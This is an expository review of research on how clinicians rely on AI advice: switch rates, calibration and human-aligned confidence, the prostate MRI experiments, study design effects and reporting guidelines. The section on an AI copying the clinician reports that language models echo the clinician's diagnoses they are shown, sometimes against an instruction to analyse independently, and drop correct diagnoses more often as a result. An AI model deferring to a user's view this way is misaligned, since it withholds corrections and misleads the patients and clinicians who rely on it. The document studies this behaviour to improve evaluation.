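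*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the general rule that accuracy rises with reliance until people follow the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right, and falls if they rely on it more than that. The best switch rate is therefore the share of disagreements in which the AI is more likely to be right. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the best switch rate can be 90%, if people's own chance of being right is below 70% in nine out of ten disagreements.

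The step moves when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If a missed disease is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the step is at the earlier break-even points of 20% when only the AI finds disease and 80% when only the clinician does. Each kind of disagreement needs its own diagram, because a combined one would hide this difference.

### When people can see the AI's confidence

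Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, plotted how often 72 lay crowd workers switched to an AI's prediction at each level of its confidence. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Each participant judged eight cases from each of five bands of AI confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

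Participants who could not see the confidence switched about equally often in every band. Those who could see it switched more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing what it was. (Their rates are shares of all cases, because they could not know when they disagreed.)

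The final predictions were no more accurate, even though the curve was steeper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so their greater willingness to switch affected few answers. When its confidence was low, their own predictions were no better than the AI's.

The step rule explains the result more fully. On average, participants were less accurate than the AI in all five bands, so the AI must have been right in more than half of the disagreements in each. Without other information, they should have followed it every time, so the best curve was a flat line at 100%. Showing the AI's confidence made participants more selective about when to follow it, although the task gave them little reason to be.

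Other experiments outside medicine suggest that people often make little use of such figures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and its confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been about 76% accurate, but after seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy.

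### Why calibrated confidence can mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can lead to poor decisions, because its probability is an average over all patients who get the same figure. A clinician may know something that divides those patients into groups with very different risks. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that this can prevent people from making the best decisions if they always trust the AI more when its confidence is higher.

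The table restates a small example from their proof as numbers of patients. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and shows how many of them have the disease.

| Doctor's own suspicion | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 300 patients it rates at 40%, 120 have the disease. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 20% of low-suspicion patients, 50% of medium-suspicion patients and 60% of high-suspicion patients have the disease.

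If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the three groups that each have 80 ill patients, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients (80%). But this policy requires the doctor to treat a high-suspicion patient when the AI's estimate is 40% and not when it is 50%. A reasonable doctor who would treat one patient would also treat any other for whom her suspicion and the AI's estimate were both at least as high. Such a doctor can make at most 420 right decisions (70%).

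A pattern like this could arise if many of the patients rated at 50% had a harmless condition that alarms doctors. The proof shows that such patterns can occur but doesn't establish that they are common. It also applies to an AI whose probabilities are exactly right given all its input data, so training a better model on the same data would not necessarily solve the problem.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that an AI's confidence should be "human-aligned", meaning that the share of patients with the disease never falls as the clinician's confidence and the AI's confidence rise. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the table, it is 60 percentage points, because the share of high-suspicion patients with the disease falls from 80% to 20% when the AI's confidence rises from 40% to 50%.

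They suggest achieving alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the clinician's confidence. The AI would then show 20% or 80% for each group in the table, and the doctor could act on that figure. This requires clinicians to rate their confidence before they see the AI's advice. Developers also need enough cases with known outcomes for every combination of the clinician's and the AI's confidence, which may be hard to collect for a rare disease.

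When confidence is perfectly aligned, the best policy is again a step. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that the clinician should treat whenever the AI's probability of disease exceeds a threshold that depends on her own confidence and the costs of errors. This also makes the policy easier to learn, because with three levels of clinician confidence and ten of AI confidence, she has to learn three thresholds instead of the right response to each of 30 combinations. But the analysis assumes that she finds out the right answer after every case, and clinicians often don't.

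### Experiments on alignment

The evidence that alignment improves real decisions comes from lay people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements from the slider experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The city-recognition task had only one violation of alignment, and people with the AI outperformed the AI alone. The other three tasks had more violations, and people with the AI did not outperform the AI alone. The four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers themselves advise caution.

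They tested the idea more directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), an experiment with 703 participants. In each round of a card game, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers biased which cards participants saw to make its probabilities less aligned with participants' own confidence in one of these groups than in the other two.

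Among participants who had first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the better guess. This comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, because biasing the cards also changed the evidence participants had.

A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards chosen in the same way as in the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities by multicalibration. The adjustment reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The researchers expect a larger gain from a more thorough adjustment.

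### When a program combines the two judgements

Some systems merge the clinician's judgement with the AI's, or assign each case to one of them, instead of leaving the final decision to the clinician. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine such systems when the person and the AI both start out well calibrated.

Calibration depends on how the cases are grouped. An AI may be calibrated for groups of patients with similar scans, and a doctor for groups with similar symptoms. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a prediction merging the two can stay calibrated for the AI's groups but generally not for the doctor's, because the program that merges them receives the AI's full probability but only the doctor's answer.

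Suppose the AI gives 200 patients a 75% chance of disease. The doctor can tell from their symptoms that the chance is 90% for half of them and 60% for the other half. She calls 90 patients in the first half and 60 in the second diseased, but within each half, her answers are unrelated to who has the disease. The program receives the same two inputs for all 150 of these patients, "75%" and "diseased". About 117 of them have the disease (90% of the 90 and 60% of the 60), so it gives each a probability of 78%. That is correct on average, but too low for the patients whose chance is 90% and too high for those whose chance is 60%.

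A common method for merging the judgements also assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors. If they use the same information, the method counts it twice, much as the radiologists described earlier treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method on 28,997 human classifications of everyday images. The merged predictions were most accurate with a version of the AI whose expected calibration error was 0.22, even though other versions were better calibrated.

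They found the reverse in a test with skin lesions, where the best-calibrated AI produced the best merged predictions. The AI saw the image, and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. No clinicians took part in either test.

Delegating cases requires the program to identify those in which the clinician is more likely to be right. It can't do so reliably when her advantage comes from something the program has no access to, such as a conversation with the patient.

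Nalisnick and colleagues doubt that multicalibration is a general solution, because there would be little reason to involve the clinician if the AI already captured everything she knows. The objection is weaker when the clinician makes the decision herself, because she must still judge the case before the AI can adjust to her stated confidence.

### Calibrated and overconfident AI

Experiments with people also suggest that better calibration does not always lead to better decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people did better when the AI's confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with a highly accurate AI, whose probabilities the researchers displayed in one of three ways, and then made judgements without it. The paper concludes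 that the best-calibrated display of the AI's probabilities is not necessarily the best for learning.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested two simulated AIs, one calibrated and one overconfident. Lay participants with a university degree, 30 per condition, answered science questions with two options. Doctors, 20 per condition, diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. The researchers could not recruit enough doctors for both AIs, so only lay participants used the overconfident one. The experiment therefore does not show how doctors respond to an overconfident AI.

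Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Both AIs showed a random confidence between 50% and 95%. The calibrated AI was right as often as its stated confidence implied, which averaged 71% overall. The overconfident AI was right 64% of the time overall, and when it showed 90% confidence, it was designed to be right about 77% of the time.

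The set-up makes it possible to estimate how much harm the overconfidence could do. Lay participants were right 67% of the time on their own, and the program decided at random whether the AI would be right, so the two sets of errors should be roughly independent. If someone disagrees with the calibrated AI when it shows 60%, the AI's chance of being right is

(0.6 × 0.33) / (0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.67) = 0.42

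so that person should keep the original answer. A participant with average accuracy should switch only when the calibrated AI shows more than 67%. For the overconfident AI, the threshold rises to about 75%. A participant who took its figures at face value would therefore make the wrong choice only when it showed between 67% and 75%, which was about a fifth of the time. Overconfidence changes the best decision only near the step.

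Srinivasan and Thomason plotted switching against participants' trust rather than the AI's confidence. Participants who reported more trust after one problem were more likely to switch on the next, whether the AI was right or wrong. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

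The correlations between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, but the researchers calculated them from the average switch rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They also pooled all participants, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between trusting and distrustful people rather than changes in one person's trust.

The researchers then tried to correct for very low and very high trust. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. In these cases, participants rejected right answers 13–31% less often, with the largest improvement for the overconfident AI. In a separate test, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8, and participants accepted wrong answers 10–23% less often. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation every time, not only when their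 trust was low, made less accurate diagnoses.

These results don't show how much overconfidence itself affected reliance, because the overconfident AI was also less accurate, and participants saw after every problem whether it had been wrong. A reliance-versus-reliability diagram for each AI would show whether participants learned to discount the overconfident AI's inflated confidence figures or switched less often at every level of confidence.

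## How study design changes the figures, and what reports should state

Researchers decide when the advice appears, how often it is wrong, which cases to include and who takes part. Each decision can change measured reliance even if clinicians treat the advice in the same way.

### Judging first or seeing the advice first

In a sequential study, clinicians answer before seeing the advice and may then feel bound to defend their answer, so the design could alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. Clinicians who see the advice first may never form an independent view.

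*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the AI, read its response and then revised their answers.

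Physicians who did not know where each answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale. The average score was 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the clinician-first group, whose answers before seeing the AI's response had averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval of 1.1 to 16. (The AI alone averaged 87%. The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

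Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the order also changed the advice. In the clinician-first group, the AI received the clinician's answers before responding. The researchers had instructed it to ignore those answers in its own analysis, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. A cleaner test would generate the AI's analysis from the case alone and vary only the point at which the clinician sees it.

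### The prostate MRI experiments

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with eight practising radiologists, who looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had established the right answer for every test case. In the first experiment, the radiologists judged 75 cases, saw the AI's answer and the areas it had marked as suspicious, and then decided again. At least 30 days later, they judged 100 cases, half of them from the first experiment, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

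Before the second experiment, the radiologists also received feedback on the first. Each saw her accuracy with and without the AI, the AI's accuracy, and how many of her changed answers were correct.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 600 | 800 |
| Accuracy of radiologists alone | 63.2% | not measured |
| Accuracy of radiologists with the AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
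| Final decisions that matched the AI's answer | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Overrides that were right | 44% (64/147) | 35% (61/173) |

In the first experiment, the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. In both experiments, they did worse with the AI than the AI did alone, although the gap was not statistically significant in the first. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to under-reliance. The paper's appendix contains enough detail to reconstruct all eight patterns for the first experiment and check that explanation.

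| Code | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 304 | 3 | 64 | 8 | 29 | 80 | 0 | 112 |

The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 cases and switched to its answer in 37. They switched in 29 of the 109 cases where the AI was right (RAIR 27%) and kept their own answer in 64 of the 72 where it was wrong (RSR 89%), which supports the researchers' conclusion. The traditional definition would have suggested the opposite, with an over-reliance rate of 65% (120/184) and an under-reliance rate of 20% (83/416). But in 112 of those 120 over-reliance cases, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

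The radiologists also showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched in 27% of the disagreements in which the AI was right and 11% of those in which it was wrong, although the 11% represents only eight switches. One radiologist disagreed with the AI in only eight cases and switched in six of them. The other seven each disagreed in 22 to 29 cases and switched in 9% to 28% of them.

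### What the second experiment can show about feedback

Chen and colleagues report that the feedback and the earlier display of the advice led radiologists to follow the AI more often. The evidence is weak, because agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points and the margin of error would be about 4.5 points even if every decision were independent. Half of the cases in the second experiment were also new, and the radiologists might have agreed with the AI on more of them anyway. On the 50 cases common to both experiments, accuracy with the AI was 65.7% in the first and 64.7% in the second.

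If reliance had changed, the experiment could not have shown why, because it introduced the feedback and the new order together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to give feedback to only half of the radiologists while showing everyone the advice at the same point.

The feedback may also have given the radiologists little reason to change. On average, they had been right in 47 of the 75 cases and the AI in 52. When a typical radiologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 14 times and the radiologist nine. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to the AI would occur about one time in five. The feedback on changes of mind covered even fewer cases, since each radiologist had changed their mind between two and seven times. Their average rating of the AI's accuracy fell from 2.4 out of 5 after the first experiment to 2.1 after the second,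 and their trust in it fell from 3 to 2.5.

The researchers also combined the eight radiologists' AI-assisted answers by majority vote. In the first experiment, the vote was right in 55 of 75 cases and the AI alone in 52, which the paper presents as a statistically significant improvement. But the paper's 95% interval for the AI's accuracy, 64.7% to 73.8%, is as narrow as one would expect from 400 cases. With 75 cases, the interval would be roughly 59% to 80%, so a difference of three cases is weak evidence that the vote is more accurate. In the second experiment, the vote was right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI in 76.

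### The gap between sessions

When clinicians judge the same cases again weeks later, some of their answers change for reasons unrelated to the advice, and these changes can look like reliance.

Suppose the ten invented clinicians reread their 1,000 cases a month later, ignored the AI and changed 10% of their answers at random. Among the 300 cases where they first disagreed with the AI, a researcher would count 30 switches to the AI's answer and report a switch fraction of 10%, although the AI had no influence.

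Cases where the clinician and the AI initially agreed give a rough check on the noise. The same clinicians would also have abandoned 70 of the 700 answers that the AI supported, and advice is unlikely to cause such changes. In the first prostate experiment, where radiologists revised their answers immediately, they abandoned an answer that the AI supported in only three of 419 cases. A high rate of such changes in a study with separate sessions would suggest that many of its apparent switches are noise. But the check probably underestimates the noise, because clinicians and AI tend to disagree on harder cases, where a second reading is more likely to differ from the first.

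### How much of the advice is wrong

Researchers who simulate an AI choose how often it is wrong. One reason to include many errors is that RSR can be measured only when the AI is wrong. But the share of advice that is wrong can determine whether the AI appears to help.

The invented clinicians in the table behave the same way throughout, and only the AI's error rate changes. After they see the advice, their accuracy rises from 78.1% to 86.3% on cases where the AI is right and falls from 62.5% to 47.5% on cases where it is wrong.

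| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 20% (original data) | AI wrong in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 76.6% | 75% | 70.3% |
| Accuracy after advice | 82.4% | 78.5% | 66.9% |
| Effect of the advice (points) | +5.8 | +3.5 | −3.4 |
| Override rate | 17.1% | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| Overrides that were right | 28% | 46% | 78% |
| RAIR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| RSR | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The advice helps these clinicians if it is wrong in fewer than about 35% of cases and harms them above that rate. When it is wrong in 50% of cases, most of their overrides are right, so they look like much better judges of the AI than when it is wrong in 10%.

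A study can show that wrong advice is harmful without showing that the AI would do harm in use. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI gave visual explanations. To predict the effect of a real system, a hospital would also need to know how often that system makes such errors.

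If researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice, readers can recalculate the overall effect for an AI of any accuracy, as in the table. The result is approximate, because clinicians who notice errors in half the cases may stop following the advice. Telling participants the right answer after each case creates the same problem, because they can discover the AI's error rate much faster than in a clinic.

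### Simulated AI and enriched case sets

The figures depend on which cases the AI gets wrong as well as how many. A simulated AI often errs on randomly chosen cases, whereas a real one tends to err on cases that clinicians also find hard.

In the first prostate experiment, the AI and the radiologist were both wrong at first in 112 of 600 decisions. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in only about 68 decisions, and they would have disagreed in about 270 instead of 181. Each would then have had more chances to correct the other. A simulated AI with randomly placed errors can therefore make teamwork look more promising than it would be with a real system of the same accuracy. Its mistakes may also be easier to spot, because some will fall on cases where the answer is obvious.

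Enriched case sets, which contain more disease than a clinic would see, distort calibration diagrams and change how far clinicians should trust each kind of advice. In the first prostate experiment, 31% of the cases were cancers, and the AI was right in half of the cases it flagged. In a group of 1,000 men of whom 100 had cancer, an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 83 of those with cancer and 329 of those without, so only 20% of its flags would be right. A radiologist who rejected every flag would be right 80% of the time in this group, but only half the time in the experiment. When the AI called a scan clear, it would be right 97% of the time, compared with 89% in the experiment.

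### Lay participants

Novices are easier to recruit than clinicians. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of them with novices, averaged 309 participants, while the prostate study had eight radiologists. But about ten of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about half of the papers acknowledged the choice of participants or tasks as a limitation.

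Experiments with lay participants can still identify effects worth testing in clinicians. For example, the radiologists' failure to take enough good advice resembles what researchers have often found with crowd workers. The size of an effect is less likely to be the same in both groups. A novice may follow the AI because she has little knowledge to check it against and her mistakes have few consequences for her. The same RAIR could therefore have quite different causes in the two groups.

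### When the advice is free text

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement and switch fractions assume a single recommendation that is either right or wrong. A language model may offer a doctor several diagnoses, arguments for and against each, and a list of tests. The doctor may accept one diagnosis, reject another and order a suggested test for a reason other than the AI's. The doctor can also accept the model's argument but not its conclusion, or the reverse, and neither measure records this.

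One solution is to code each component of the answer separately. Suppose a doctor and an AI each list three possible causes of a patient's chest pain, and the doctor then revises her list.

| Diagnosis | Doctor's first list | AI's list | Doctor's final list | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | yes | yes | yes | Agreed from the start |
| Pneumonia | yes | no | yes | Kept without the AI's support |
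| Heart failure | yes | no | no | Dropped |
| Pericarditis | no | yes | yes | Adopted from the AI |
| Heart attack | no | yes | no | Suggested by the AI but not adopted |

Two of the doctor's three final diagnoses match the AI's list, but she adopted only one of them from the AI. She took up one of its two new suggestions. If experts then decide which diagnoses belong on the list, every row can receive one of the eight codes.

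With this method, the rows are not independent if the form has room for only three diagnoses, because adopting pericarditis forces the doctor to drop another. A diagnosis missing from the AI's list has also not necessarily been ruled out. Researchers should therefore ask doctors and the AI for lists of the same length. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave five diagnoses and seven next steps, while doctors had to give three of each.

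For longer texts, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a draft changes after the user sees the AI's output. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and semantic similarity estimates how close their meanings are. Both can capture partial reliance, but using them as the only measures of a clinical decision is risky because a tiny edit can reverse a finding, such as deleting "no" from "no sign of bleeding".

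When clinicians converse with an AI, researchers can save the clinician's answer after each exchange to see when it changed. Counting messages is a poor substitute. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the 43 doctors in the clinician-first group wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its response. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people check the AI's sources, since someone who accepts a right answer without checking it might have accepted a wrong one too.

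### When the AI copies the clinician

The judge-advisor design assumes that the advice does not depend on the initial judgement. Language models can violate this assumption, as they did when doctors entered their own answers first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight language models. They ran each model on the case alone and then on the case with a clinician's reasoning, which they supplied. They told the models to conduct their own analysis.

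When an AI model was given the clinician's diagnoses, it listed at least three of them in 93.5% of runs, compared with 65.8% when it worked without them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers could use the unaided runs to separate copying from agreement that would have happened anyway.

When the clinician's reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, but part of that gain came from copying the clinician's list.

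Copying can leave the usual measures unchanged, as the invented data show. Suppose the AI copies the clinician's answer in 40% of the 300 initial disagreements, whether or not the clinician is right. It then offers 105 corrections instead of 175 and contradicts 75 right answers instead of 125. If clinicians respond to the remaining disagreements as before, RAIR stays at 40% and RSR at 72%. But final accuracy falls from 78.5% to 77.1%, because clinicians never see 70 of the corrections.

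For each case, a study of a language model should therefore save both the advice the clinician saw and the model's answer without the clinician's input. Researchers can use the second output to calculate how many corrections were lost.

### The case against measuring reliance

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on clinical AI focuses too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They call this the "TRAP" and give four reasons why such measures can miss what the AI contributes.

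Reliance on AI advice is seldom all or nothing, since clinicians may follow part of a recommendation or take an idea from it. Experiments also often give the AI an unrealistic role. Advice that a clinician considers carefully in a study may be useless in a hospital if it appears after she has placed the order.

The third reason is that the AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis from an AI might mislead a clinician but also prompt her to order a test that reveals the correct one. The fourth is that clinicians use AI in ways its designers did not plan, such as drawing on its explanations to justify a decision to colleagues or to talk to patients.

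Whether the third objection holds depends on the direction of the error. If the AI wrongly suggests disease, a follow-up test may well correct the mistake, but if it wrongly suggests that a patient is healthy, there may be no follow-up test. Researchers would have to follow patients beyond the first decision to find out how often errors are corrected, and they could use a measure of reliance to choose which patients to follow.

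Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep using these measures, but only where they fit the AI's role and in more realistic settings. Ibrahim and colleagues expect common behavioural measures to remain essential alongside newer ones. Raees and Papangelis argue for more consistent measures so that researchers can compare studies.

Reliance measures can still show whether a piece of advice changed a decision for better or worse. A hospital that buys software to flag fractures needs to know how often false flags overturn correct readings, even if the software has other benefits. In the first prostate experiment, radiologists changed eight correct judgements to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice and corrected 29 wrong ones. These counts don't show whether patients fared better or whether the software was worth the extra time. On the 50 shared cases, radiologists took a median of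 145 seconds when they judged first and then revised, compared with 123 seconds for the first judgement alone.

The critique is most persuasive as a warning against comparing results across different uses of AI. Sivaraman and colleagues note that an AI may act as an assistant, a colleague, a reference manual or an alarm, and that results from one role may not apply to another. An RSR of 89% for a second opinion on a scan is weak evidence of how the same radiologists would respond to an alarm.

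### What the reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines cover much of the research on clinicians and AI. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for small, early evaluations of AI decision support in live clinical use. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for randomised trials.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints the DECIDE-AI checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Under item 12, which covers reliance most directly, authors should report how far users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its recommendations and, if applicable, whether they changed their minds because of it. Item 10 covers how often users used the system, and item 5 covers when they used it and who made the final decision.

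A study could satisfy much of item 12 without giving readers enough to judge reliance, because the item doesn't specify a denominator or require the initial judgements. For example, a study could report only an agreement fraction, which includes cases in which clinicians already agreed with the AI before they saw its advice.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general guideline for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Item 5(v) requires reports to specify the AI's output, and item 5(vi) requires them to explain how it contributed to decisions. If a system gives a probability of skin cancer, the report should state the probability above which doctors were meant to remove the lesion and describe any differences between how they were meant to decide and how they did. Item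 19 covers the AI's errors. No item requires a count of how often clinicians followed the advice, but Liu and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum.

### How far studies comply

*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) found six studies that compared patients or users with and without an AI tool in real clinical care. Only two assessed agreement between clinicians and the AI. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI, and most did not report whether clinicians had acted on the recommendations. In one study, only a quarter of intensive care physicians said they used the tool regularly.

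Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found similar gaps in 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, which reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. These low scores partly reflect when the studies were published and what they tested. Nine of the glaucoma studies and at least three of the six on respiratory failure appeared before the DECIDE-AI guideline was published. Some of the glaucoma studies tested only an algorithm's accuracy, without clinicians, so they could not have measured clinicians' agreement.

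Compliance with this reporting requirement appears better in the latest trials. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of trials published up to April 2026. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians fully explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, compared with six of 38 on tools for patients or lay people. But authors can meet this requirement by describing the procedure. Ko and colleagues assessed it using questions about matters such as training and departures from the planned procedure, not about how often clinicians followed the advice.

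Other omissions make the results hard to reproduce. Only 23% of the 74 reports gave full details of the AI version, 27% included the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and 36.5% fully reported on the AI's errors. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, although the prompt can determine whether a model sees the clinician's answer or how many diagnoses it offers.

### What readers need to recompute the measures

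The appendix to the prostate study made it possible to calculate RAIR, RSR and the traditional rates, none of which the paper reports in that form. Any study of yes-or-no advice can allow the same checks by publishing five things:

- The eight counts for initial judgement, advice and final decision. Studies with more than two possible answers should publish the answers themselves, and concurrent studies should give the four counts they have and state that they recorded no initial judgement.
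- The denominator of every percentage, including how much advice clinicians saw, how much they never opened and which cases the researchers left out.
- Anonymised results for each clinician and case, so that readers can see differences between clinicians and allow for clustering.
- Calibration plots for the AI and, where clinicians gave probabilities, for the clinicians before and after advice. Each plot needs intervals, the number of cases behind each point and the sampling rates if the case set was enriched.
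- How the researchers established the right answer, including which patients had a definitive test, whether expert reviewers saw the AI's advice and how often they disagreed.
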